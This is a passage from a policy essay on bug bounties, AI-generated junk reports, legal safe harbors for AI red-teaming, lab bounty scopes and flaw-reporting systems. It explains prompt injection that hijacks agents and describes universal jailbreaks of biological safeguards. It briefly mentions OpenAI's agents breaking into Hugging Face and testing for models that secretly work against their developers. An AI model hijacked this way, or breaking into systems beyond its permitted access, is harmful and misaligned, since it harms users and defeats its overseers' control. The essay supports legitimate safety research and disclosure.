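Stenberg suspected that money explained much of curl's trouble, but there was evidence against this even before the bounty ended. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that also paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the previous year, the number of reports to curl had risen sharply, while theirs had stayed flat or fallen slightly. At Stenberg's talk in February, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty said its security reports had risen by 600%.

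Better tools probably account for most of the recovery in quality, because many projects saw it at about the same time and are unlikely to have all ended a bounty that winter. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer quoted in Willison (2026), says the Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to about ten, with slop accounting for the increase, and then in early 2026 to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. More than twenty other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, in what he called an unscientific poll.

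Skilled people were also sending curl good AI-assisted findings while the bounty was still running. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers used a specialized code-analysis tool, sorted through its results himself and sent the team the most promising ones. AI companies released stronger models in February 2026, just as curl stopped paying, so curl's before-and-after figures can't be used to separate the effect of ending the bounty from the effect of better models.

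Ending curl's reward may still have helped keep junk reports away, and Google's experience offers some support for that. Google's bounty for open-source software, launched in 2022, paid between $100 and $31,337 per report, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). On October 1, 2026, long after the tools had improved, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. It blamed a surge of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Around the same time, Stenberg said that curl, which paid nothing, had seen almost no slop since spring.

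The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Google gave no figures and did not say whether AI tools had produced the submissions, as The Hacker News points out. Most reports can also be invalid in a program that is doing rather well. About 85% of the reports curl received in spring 2026 were not confirmed as vulnerabilities. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports many JavaScript projects, says that two of them, Express and Lodash, reject 70 to 90% of reports. Google's share of valid reports may have been much lower than curl's, or the share may have been similar and Google less willing to tolerate it.

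Google still accepts reports about its supply chain, such as ways to tamper with its code before users download it, and sends people with other findings to its remaining programs. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, says that one of these pays for security improvements rather than for reports of flaws. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but hasn't given a date for reopening.

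Other programs cut their spending because they were getting too many findings, regardless of quality. The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions in spring 2026 after awarding more than $1.5 million since 2012. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. As a result, Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, lost its bounty but continued to accept unpaid reports.

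Google kept paying for reports of flaws in its Chrome browser but changed the rewards. SecurityWeek reports that some are now a tenth of what they were, while a complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000. Google still expected its total payouts to rise in 2026, from a record $17.1 million in 2025. The lower rewards give people less reason to report common flaws in bulk, but anyone who finds a rare and dangerous one still has plenty of reason to report it.

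### Making reporters check their own work

Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags had studied the problem a decade earlier, in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016). Their model treats looking for flaws and checking whether they are real as separate work. If a program pays for valid reports and charges nothing for invalid ones, a bug hunter earns money by looking for flaws and saves time by leaving the program's staff to check them.

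Suppose a bug bounty hunter's software flags 20 possible flaws, one of which is real and would earn him $500. Checking all 20 would take him ten hours. If he can submit them all without penalty, he gets the $500 whether he checks or not, so he skips the checking. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags examine three ways to get hunters to check their reports before submitting them.

A program can set an *accuracy threshold*, a minimum share of a hunter's reports that must be valid. If it is 25%, he can submit at most three false reports along with the real one, so he has to weed out the other 16. A program can instead set a *rate limit*. If he may submit only five reports and picks them at random, he has a one in four chance of including the real flaw and expects to earn $125. Checking all 20 first would raise his expected earnings to $500, a gain of $37.50 per hour of checking. A program can also pay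 hunters extra for validating their own reports.

The argument for paying extra is that checking takes beginners longer than experts, but a threshold or a limit holds both to the same standard. Extra pay lets each hunter check as much as is worthwhile. The model is less useful when reporters don't realize they need to check, like the people Stenberg describes, who trusted a chatbot and believed they had found something.

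Node.js tried a version of the accuracy threshold. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that the project began requiring a minimum "Signal" after more than 30 reports arrived over a month of winter holidays. Signal is HackerOne's score for the quality of a person's past reports. Newcomers, who have no score, could at first send a limited number of reports. On February 19, the project stopped accepting newcomers' reports through HackerOne and told them to contact the security team on a chat service instead.

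Node.js received 65 reports in March, up from an average of about 15 a month over the previous two years, even though newcomers were shut out of HackerOne. Many of the reports presumably came from people with good records who had started using the new tools. Meanwhile, a first-time reporter who had discovered a serious flaw had to find the right chat channel and persuade a volunteer to listen.

For safety claims, a reputation score would also be a problem because it depends on the lab's own past decisions. If a lab wrongly rejects a researcher's first two challenges, it also lowers the score she needs to file a third. People who raise unusual or unwelcome objections would lose access first. An independent appeal, like the one to MITRE, would reduce this danger, but only if someone outside the lab could see enough of the evidence to decide.

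Rate limits don't require anyone to judge a report's quality, and Stenberg listed them among the features he would like in a reporting system. But a cap on each person doesn't limit how many people submit, and it works only if one person can't easily pass for several. Anyone who could open a new curl account after a ban could have evaded a cap the same way. A cap also holds back the most productive researchers, who may have more good reports than it allows. For challenges to safety claims, a limit of a few open complaints per person would probably hinder few individual researchers, since a serious test takes weeks. A watchdog group that follows a dozen labs would reach the limit sooner.

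HackerOne has made it harder to open multiple accounts. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, writes that since the summer people have had to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty program. Programs that pay no reward remain open to everyone. Verification makes it harder to evade a ban by opening a new account, but it could deter a lab employee or contractor who can report a problem safely only if they stay anonymous.

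Google came closest to the third idea, but it required proof of checking instead of paying extra for it. According to *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, its open-source program had begun to require stronger evidence for some reports before the freeze, such as a fix the project had already accepted or a demonstration in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. These requirements did not prevent the freeze. Node.js more modestly required any demonstration to be written in JavaScript, which spared its volunteers from translating examples from other languages.

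A demand for proof is fair when the reporter can produce it. Someone who claims a jailbreak defeats a lab's safeguards can supply the prompt, and the lab can reasonably ignore him until he does. A researcher who doubts a lab's private tests for biological risks can't provide equivalent proof, but the lab could ask her for the best evidence available from outside, such as contradictions in the published documents.

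Recipients can also reduce the work of reading reports. HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, its highest volume ever. Lee says its AI agents now process close to half of all reports, closing clear spam, duplicates and reports outside a program's rules, and that they make these simpler decisions at least as accurately as the company's human analysts. If the reporter comments on an automatic rejection, a person reviews it. When triage takes less work, a program has less reason to discourage people from sending reports, but these figures come from HackerOne, which sells the service, and cover only the easy cases.

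## Protection from suits and bans: the safe harbor for AI research

Anyone can download curl's source code and test it without its maintainers' approval, but the strongest AI models run on their makers' computers. An outside researcher needs an account to test one, and the lab whose safety claim she doubts can close that account. Even a small risk of a ban can keep her silent if her other work depends on the same lab's models. A lab can lower that risk by offering a safe harbor.

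### What a tester risks

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors described the risk of suits and bans in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They found that the terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited much of what safety testers do, including jailbreaking.

Longpre and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had good reasons for some of them.

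The exception is the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts, lost those too without a refund, and still finished the project. The company also amended its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against anyone who used the service to try to infringe intellectual property.

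Fear of bans also affects what people test. Longpre and colleagues heard from other researchers that many wait for someone else to go first, pick milder attacks than the ones that worry them, or share results only with close contacts. These researchers did much of their testing on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and run without an account, and on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. These impressions came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they leave out anyone who gave up.

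### What two federal agencies left open

A test that breaches a contract could also violate two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or beyond the authorization given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Companies can sue under both laws, and some violations are crimes.

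In May 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice reduced the criminal risk by telling prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research (press release, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). Good faith means looking for or fixing a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if the flaws are real.

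The U.S. Department of Justice's full policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, also rules out charging someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the public. This should help most people who try jailbreaks through their own accounts, whether or not they are studying security.

But the department treats permission as withdrawn once a company clearly revokes it, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the recipient understands. Suppose a lab sends such a letter to two people, and both keep testing its chatbot. One is looking for a flaw that exposes other users' conversations, and she can still rely on the exception for security research. The other is measuring how often the chatbot encourages people's delusions. He isn't looking for a security flaw in the ordinary sense, so the policy may no longer protect him.

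In April 2024 HackerOne asked the department to close this gap by not prosecuting good-faith testing for harms such as discrimination, toxic content and misinformation (*Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, 2024). Later that year a senior department official said her division was revising its guidance on disclosing flaws to cover AI, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. When HackerOne launched its own AI safe harbor in January 2026, its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

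Even security researchers have limited protection. The Justice Department's policy guides prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing in civil court, a risk the law firm Wilson Sonsini flagged in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022). Defendants can't enforce the policy in court, and the department can rewrite it.

Section 1201 has been less of a threat than researchers feared. Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption to let people study bias in AI models. A group of academics, HackerOne and others asked for a broader one that would also cover other harmful outputs. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the office recommended refusing, largely because the researchers probably weren't breaking that law. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule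 Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

She reasoned that testers who open a new account after a ban are using valid credentials, so they haven't circumvented an access control. Spacing out requests to stay under a usage limit is closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and a jailbreak prompt passes through the same filters as any other prompt. A federal telecommunications agency that advises on these exemptions agreed with most of her reasoning, but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention.

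The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the Copyright Office's reasoning good news, because a researcher threatened under section 1201 over a jailbreak may now have grounds to call the threat baseless. It also warned that the office had not granted an exemption. Someone who breaks encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably still violates the law.

The copyright decision and the charging policy can lead to different results when a banned tester opens a new account. She is probably safe under section 1201. But if the ban notice clearly revoked her permission to use the service, prosecutors could treat her use of the new account as unauthorized access under the CFAA.

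The two sides also disagreed about how much evidence of a chilling effect was enough. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that nobody had named a project dropped because of section 1201. That test is hard to meet because people seldom write about research they decided not to do. There was better evidence that account bans hinder research. One team of jailbreak researchers had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. The office reasonably concluded that the real obstacle was the platforms' terms and how they enforce them. A copyright exemption would not reduce researchers' fear of losing their accounts.

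The office suggested that Congress might wish to act. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) had made a similar case that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They wrote that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for AI safety researchers.

### Two promises from the lab, and duties for the tester

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies, without waiting for a law, offer researchers a *legal safe harbor* against lawsuits and a *technical safe harbor* against account suspensions. More than 350 researchers signed an open letter in support.

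Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, bring no section 1201 claim, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts that researchers use for such work. It couldn't restrict a project because the results might hurt the company's interests. It would offer an access program with independent review of proposals, let researchers appeal suspensions, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalized.

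In return, researchers could test only the systems the company had listed, and would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They couldn't disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users. A tester who came across someone's private information would have to stop, report it at once and delete any copies.

The proposal includes a sketch of how a lab could tell a researcher from an attacker. Researchers would register in advance, giving their institution, the account they planned to use, their timetable and the prohibited topics they meant to explore. If the lab's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. Otherwise, they would check whether the user belonged to a recognized research institution, whether the flagged prompts matched the plan, and whether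 there was evidence that the user had broken the disclosure rules. If they still had doubts, they could suspend the account and contact the institution. The user could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

The deadline for reviewing a suspension matters a lot. In the filing-threshold model, a researcher expects to gain $50 from a challenge, but a 1% risk of a permanent ban has an expected cost of $500 because $50,000 of her other work depends on her account. If that work is spread evenly over a year and a reviewer is sure to restore her account after a month, a suspension costs her about $4,200. The expected cost of the same 1% risk falls to $42, which gives her a small reason to go ahead. A promise not to sue would not help her if she was worried about the ban.

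Longpre and colleagues compared their proposal with the policies of seven developers in early 2024.

| Developer | Promise of legal protection | Appeal against a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | None found |
| Meta | Security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | None found |
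| Cohere | No formal promise, but it allowed adversarial tests if testers reported harmful outputs immediately | None found |
| Google | None | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

OpenAI added model safety research to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the paper, though the exact scope of that protection remained unclear. An appeals process didn't necessarily help much. Midjourney had one, yet the paper cites Southen's case as an example of suspension with no opportunity to appeal.

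### Judging how people test, not whether they are right

A deposit or a loser-pays rule costs people money when they are wrong. A safe harbor protects a researcher whether or not the lab upholds her finding, as long as she follows the rules on disclosure, privacy and harm. She has much more control over her compliance than over a reviewer's opinion, and she can check most of it before she starts.

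The graduate student who wrongly accused a lab of overstating its refusal rate had tested through her own account and harmed nobody. If the lab had a safe harbor and she had followed its disclosure rules, the lab couldn't ban her for the mistake. The security firm that demanded a consulting contract in exchange for keeping quiet about a working jailbreak would lose its protection because of the threat, even though its finding was correct.

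The retired teacher who treated a chatbot's "confession" as proof of a cover-up would also keep his protection, since he did no harm. So would someone who sends a lab hundreds of plausible but worthless reports, unless the lab's rules also prohibited spam. A safe harbor therefore doesn't reduce the junk that staff have to read. It is valuable because it removes a risk that falls mostly on people with something to lose, such as a researcher who may have two years of work tied to an account that a junk sender could easily replace.

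Registration would discourage some frivolous challenges, because a person would have to describe a plan and name an institution before testing. It would also exclude people with valid challenges. Southen, an artist, might have been rejected for not belonging to a recognized research institution. Longpre and colleagues' partial solution is to let universities and nonprofits vouch for researchers in their own networks. These organizations would be responsible for any misuse of the accounts they authorized, which would give them a reason to be selective, and perhaps to turn away people with unusual ideas.

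The duty of confidentiality can also delay the correction of inaccurate safety claims. If a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to write attack code, a 90-day delay gives the lab time to fix the problem before criminals learn of it. But if she finds that a lab overstated a test result, there may be nothing dangerous to conceal, and customers and officials would rely on the wrong figure for another 90 days. A lab could solve this by applying the delay only to details that would help an attacker.

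### What companies have adopted

Progress was slow at first. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered outside testers comprehensive protection. A separate proposal for reporting AI flaws, which Stanford HAI described in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, repeated the call for both kinds of safe harbor.

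On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. It complements the company's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor*, which has covered traditional security research since 2022. According to HackerOne's guidance, the new version also covers research into unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards. The company lists the 2024 memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre among the recommendations it followed. The table compares the 2024 proposal with HackerOne's announcement and guidance.

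| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Any behavior that the usage policy prohibits | Good-faith testing of AI behavior, including safety bypasses |
| Lawsuits by the company | None against people who follow the rules | None over good-faith research |
| Terms of service | Waived as far as the research requires | "Limited exemptions" |
| Lawsuits by others | Company makes the researcher's good faith known | Company supports the researcher |
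| Account suspensions | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, appeals and reinstatement | No stated commitment |
| Judge of good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone |

HackerOne's safe harbor differs most from the 2024 proposal in how it handles suspensions. A lab would look foolish banning someone for breaking a rule it had waived, so the exemptions from the terms of service may give researchers some protection. But HackerOne describes no appeals process, deadline or duty to reinstate anyone. For a researcher who depends on her account, the 2024 proposal's protection from lawsuits is less valuable than its protection from suspension.

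A company also still decides what people may test. HackerOne explains that adopting a safe harbor doesn't change a program's scope, which depends on the systems the company has listed. A lab could adopt the AI safe harbor and still leave its newest model off the list.

HackerOne turns on its Gold Standard safe harbor by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement of the AI version doesn't name any company that has adopted it. The announcement mentions Anthropic as a customer, but customers haven't necessarily adopted the safe harbor.

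Even the older standard may be less common than HackerOne's phrase "widely adopted" suggests. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), published on the website of the security tool pwnkit, found that 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account in May 2026 (29%) had adopted it. The raw data is private, and another account might see a different set of programs. Some programs that haven't adopted the standard may have safe harbors in their own words.

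CyberScoop described OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping fairly tight control over outside security research. OpenAI selects members of a testing network through applications and assigns their work, and it has a separate program for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, with no more intrusion than the tester needs to prove it. That definition fits a search for security flaws, but someone who reruns a refusal test to check a published figure has a different purpose and may not know whether the policy protects her.

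Anthropic also asks testers not to reveal a vulnerability to the public or "a third party" without notice. It says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But read literally, "a third party" could include a regulator. A lab that wants outsiders to trust its safe harbor could state that testers may always tell the authorities.

### Who decides what good faith is

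In 2024, Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies give up this discretion. A company that keeps it can deny protection to a researcher who has embarrassed it, so its promise gives critics little assurance.

HackerOne agrees that a company shouldn't decide alone. It says that if the two sides can't agree, they should look to common best practices in security research. Security researchers have argued for years about cases such as a copied customer database, so their practices are helpful there. They are less helpful when a tester has spent a week persuading a chatbot to encourage self-harm, because AI safety research has fewer settled customs. HackerOne doesn't say who would make the final decision, so a serious dispute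 could still end up in court, where the researcher would face the legal costs she wanted to avoid.

An independent reviewer of suspensions would be cheaper and faster than a court. Longpre and colleagues suggested recruiting reviewers with the help of organizations in the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a U.S. government pilot program that shares computing resources with researchers. They also wanted companies to publish the criteria and outcomes, so that outsiders could see if a lab kept suspending its critics. The reviewers would probably need to see the flagged conversations and the lab's reasons, but they wouldn't have to decide whether the lab's safety claim was true, so the job is easier than judging the challenge itself and more people are qualified to do it.

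### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Labs have good reasons to be cautious. Someone trying to build a weapon and someone testing whether a model would help with that may type the same prompts. Labs also want to protect trade secrets and sensitive data, and reviewing appeals takes staff time. The U.S. Copyright Office raised the concern that running large numbers of prompts on someone else's servers without authorization costs money and could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

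Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules. A company can examine a tester's conduct afterwards, and an attacker posing as a researcher would gain no protection. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, which always come after the event, but weaker for suspensions, because a lab may need to cut off an attacker before he gets what he wants. The stakes have also risen since 2024, now that OpenAI rates its model Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

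A lab will also tend to ban too many people, because it bears little of the cost when it is wrong. Suppose monitoring flags 100 accounts whose owners all say they are doing research. One belongs to an attacker who would cause $100,000 of harm, and the other 99 belong to honest researchers. Permanently banning an honest researcher costs the public $5,000 in lost testing but costs the lab only $50 in lost business. Banning all 100 prevents $100,000 of harm and costs the lab $4,950, but it costs the public $495,000 in lost testing.

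Suppose instead that the lab suspends all 100 accounts and an independent reviewer restores the 99 honest ones after a month. If the research was spread over a year, the public loses about $41,000 of it and still avoids the $100,000 of harm. With these numbers, suspending first and reviewing quickly is better for the public than either banning everyone or leaving every account open. But if the reviewer doesn't recognize the attacker and restores his account, and he then causes the harm, the suspensions will have achieved nothing.

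Registration should make that less likely, because an attacker would need an institution to confirm his story. Longpre and colleagues think this would rule out the vast majority of malicious actors, but they offer no test of this. They acknowledge that others may weigh the risk of misuse differently, and they call for more evidence on the tradeoff.

### People the promise doesn't bind, and promises that end

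A lab can make promises only for itself. HackerOne's safe harbor covers systems that the adopting company owns or controls. But many people use a lab's model inside another company's product, such as a bank's customer service chatbot. If a researcher tests the model there, the bank could still close her account or sue, whatever the lab has promised. The lab's support might help her in court, but it wouldn't cover her legal fees unless the lab had agreed to pay them.

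A company also can't waive criminal law. If a lab authorizes a test, prosecutors would have trouble arguing that the tester lacked authorization under the CFAA. But in some places it can be a crime to knowingly get a model to produce certain material, especially images, even for research. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own.

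A company can also change its mind. Twitter, for example, offered researchers special access to its data in 2021 and later shut the program down. HackerOne makes this a little harder by locking the AI safe harbor once a customer turns it on, so that only a HackerOne employee can turn it off. Its guidance also rules out retroactively removing protection from good-faith work already done, but a researcher partway through a two-year project could still lose protection for the rest of it. A lab could reduce this risk by promising a year's notice before ending its safe harbor and by letting registered projects finish under the old rules.

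## Choosing what and whom to hear: AI labs' bounties, invitations and embedded assessors

A safe harbor protects people who test a model, but it doesn't oblige the lab to read their findings. Labs limit what they read mainly through *scope*, a list of the kinds of report they accept, and through invitations, which let them choose whom they hear from. Neither costs the challenger money, but scope can exclude even a researcher who is certain of her result and so needn't worry about a deposit.

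### What OpenAI pays the public to find

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that may not count as security flaws. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) invites reports of hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls, including bans. An agent is an AI system that acts for a user, for example by browsing the web. An attacker can hijack an agent by *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads and obeys. The agent might then send the attacker the user's private files.

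Under OpenAI's bounty, a hijacking attack qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, this rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating one-off results. Reporters can also test their attacks against the rule before filing. But it excludes some dangerous attacks. If a malicious email hijacks an agent only 20% of the time, an attacker who sends ten has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. OpenAI also doesn't say how many trials the success rate should be based on. If its staff ran ten, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would have a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times.

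OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks. Its examples are prompts that make a model use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine, and people could send thousands of those without making anyone safer. But one sentence of its rules puts all jailbreaks out of scope, while another excludes policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", so a researcher whose jailbreak produces working attack code can't tell whether OpenAI will consider it.

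The announcement doesn't state any reward amounts. For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay, and it looks for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In the filing-threshold model, this discretion has the same effect as a lower chance of success. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that her report is correct but sees only an even chance that OpenAI will decide it qualifies. Her chance of getting paid is 45%, so $900 worth of work makes financial sense only if she expects a reward above $2,000. Publishing reward amounts and past decisions would encourage her without attracting people whose reports are plainly out of scope.

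### A bigger prize for people OpenAI selects

OpenAI handles the most worrying jailbreaks privately. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was making a temporary program permanent and doubling the reward to $50,000. To win, a tester must find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that defeats the model's safeguards across a set of biology questions OpenAI chose in advance. OpenAI may choose to pay smaller amounts for partial success.

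Applicants give OpenAI their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement. A $50,000 prize open to everyone would attract many people who are unlikely to win, because even a 2% chance would justify spending time worth up to $1,000. Polinsky and Rubinfeld would add a penalty for losing. OpenAI uses an application form instead, which is easier on applicants with little money but harder on those with unusual backgrounds. Screening also has a safety purpose, since a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons is dangerous if malicious people get it.

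A successful entry would be strong evidence against a claim that the model's biological safeguards are adequate. But the nondisclosure agreement, whose terms the announcement doesn't describe, might keep the public from learning of it. OpenAI could keep the details secret and still report how many people tried, how long they spent and how many succeeded. It doesn't promise those figures in the announcement, but they would help outsiders judge the safety claim.

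### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Other labs' programs have similar boundaries. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by AI developers, cybersecurity organizations and groups that collect reports of AI failures. The table shows six of these systems and the one the researchers built. CISA is the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency, and ATLAS is MITRE's collection of attacks on AI systems.

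| Reporting system | Covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI's content reports | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
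| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Flaws and incidents of any kind | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Google sorts attacks that use prompts into four categories and accepts three of them in its bounty program. If people get a model to produce prohibited content, Google sends them to separate channels. Anthropic's form covers vulnerabilities in its own systems.

None of these company forms has an obvious place for a report that a published safety claim is false. The graduate student who measured a 70% refusal rate where the lab had reported 94% hasn't found a vulnerability in the usual sense, and no incident has occurred. OpenAI's case-by-case clause might cover her report, but she would have to argue that a wrong percentage gives someone a direct path to harming users. The reviewers who thought Anthropic had consulted too few experts about chemical and biological weapons would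 have an even harder time, because they had no faulty behavior to demonstrate.

Even FLARE-AI, which accepts every kind of flaw, defines a flaw as something that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. An overstated test score doesn't clearly fit that definition. A tester could report the underlying weakness, and the lab could fix it without correcting the document where it told customers the weakness didn't exist.

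The lack of a channel can also hurt the lab. An employee could have told the student in one sentence that she had tested a different version of the model. With nowhere to ask, she posted her accusation publicly. A place to question published figures would let labs correct some honest mistakes before they became false alarms, with little effort from anyone.

A bounty would work best for claims precise enough to be proved wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A lab could begin with its test scores, publishing the model version and grading rules and paying anyone who shows that a score is wrong. A judgment that safeguards are "sufficient" would be much harder to put a bounty on.

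### Short forms, detailed reports and missing names

Longpre and colleagues heard in their consultations that people who report flaws want short forms, while people who receive the reports want detail. A lab trying to reproduce a problem needs to know the model, its version, whether the reporter used the website or another company's product, and sometimes the country, since laws differ. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest. If the student's lab had offered a form with a field for the version, her error might have come to light as soon as she filled it in.

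Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies has to locate each company's form and answer overlapping questions each time. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on competitors' models, but the study found little evidence that developers pass reports to each other. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed.

FLARE-AI is meant to reduce both burdens by asking questions in stages. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting bad medical advice, for instance, doesn't have to describe an attacker. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter with more evidence can fill in up to 30. If she reports that the flaw involves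 abuse material, the system refers her to the proper authorities instead of taking the report, because possessing or sending such evidence can be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on this.

The finished report is machine-readable, and the reporter can keep it or send it to several developers, government agencies and databases at once. In the filing-threshold model, this lowers a challenger's preparation cost c, and the added detail lowers the reader's triage cost t.

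Easier filing also helps people who send frivolous reports. If one such report reaches 20 organizations and each spends $100 on triage, they waste $2,000 in total. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution feature unless it has proper access controls. They haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI produces more valid reports or faster triage. So far they have watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws, and fixed the confusing terms and missing options the researchers pointed out.

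Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's, the AI Incident Database and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle security flaws. Anonymity protects employees who could lose their jobs for reporting a false safety claim, and researchers who could lose their accounts. But a lab can't easily pay an anonymous reporter or ask her a question, and it can't use her record to decide how soon to read her report. These problems are smaller when the report includes a prompt that staff can run themselves than when it describes something said in a meeting.

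FLARE-AI partly avoids this problem. A reporter can create and download her report without identifying herself or storing anything on the system's servers, but she still has to find a recipient that will accept an anonymous report.

### What has come of the 2025 proposals

Some of the same researchers had set out a broader plan a year earlier in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the paper behind the flaw-reporting framework that Stanford HAI described. They proposed a standard flaw report and rules of conduct for testers; broad disclosure programs with legal safe harbors at companies that build general-purpose models; and a shared system for getting reports to everyone affected.

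FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and a working demonstration of the shared system. Its developers consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and several organizations have committed to receiving reports through it. Company programs have progressed more slowly. OpenAI's safety bounty covers more than a traditional security program but excludes much of what safety researchers study, and HackerOne's AI safe harbor protects testers only at companies that have adopted it. A standard form can make reports easier to send, but each lab still decides whether it has to act on them.

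### Letting a few outsiders see the evidence

Some labs have started bringing selected evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to do most of their testing on finished models shortly before release. Apollo says such tests could not have caught problems like the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, an AI-sharing platform, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

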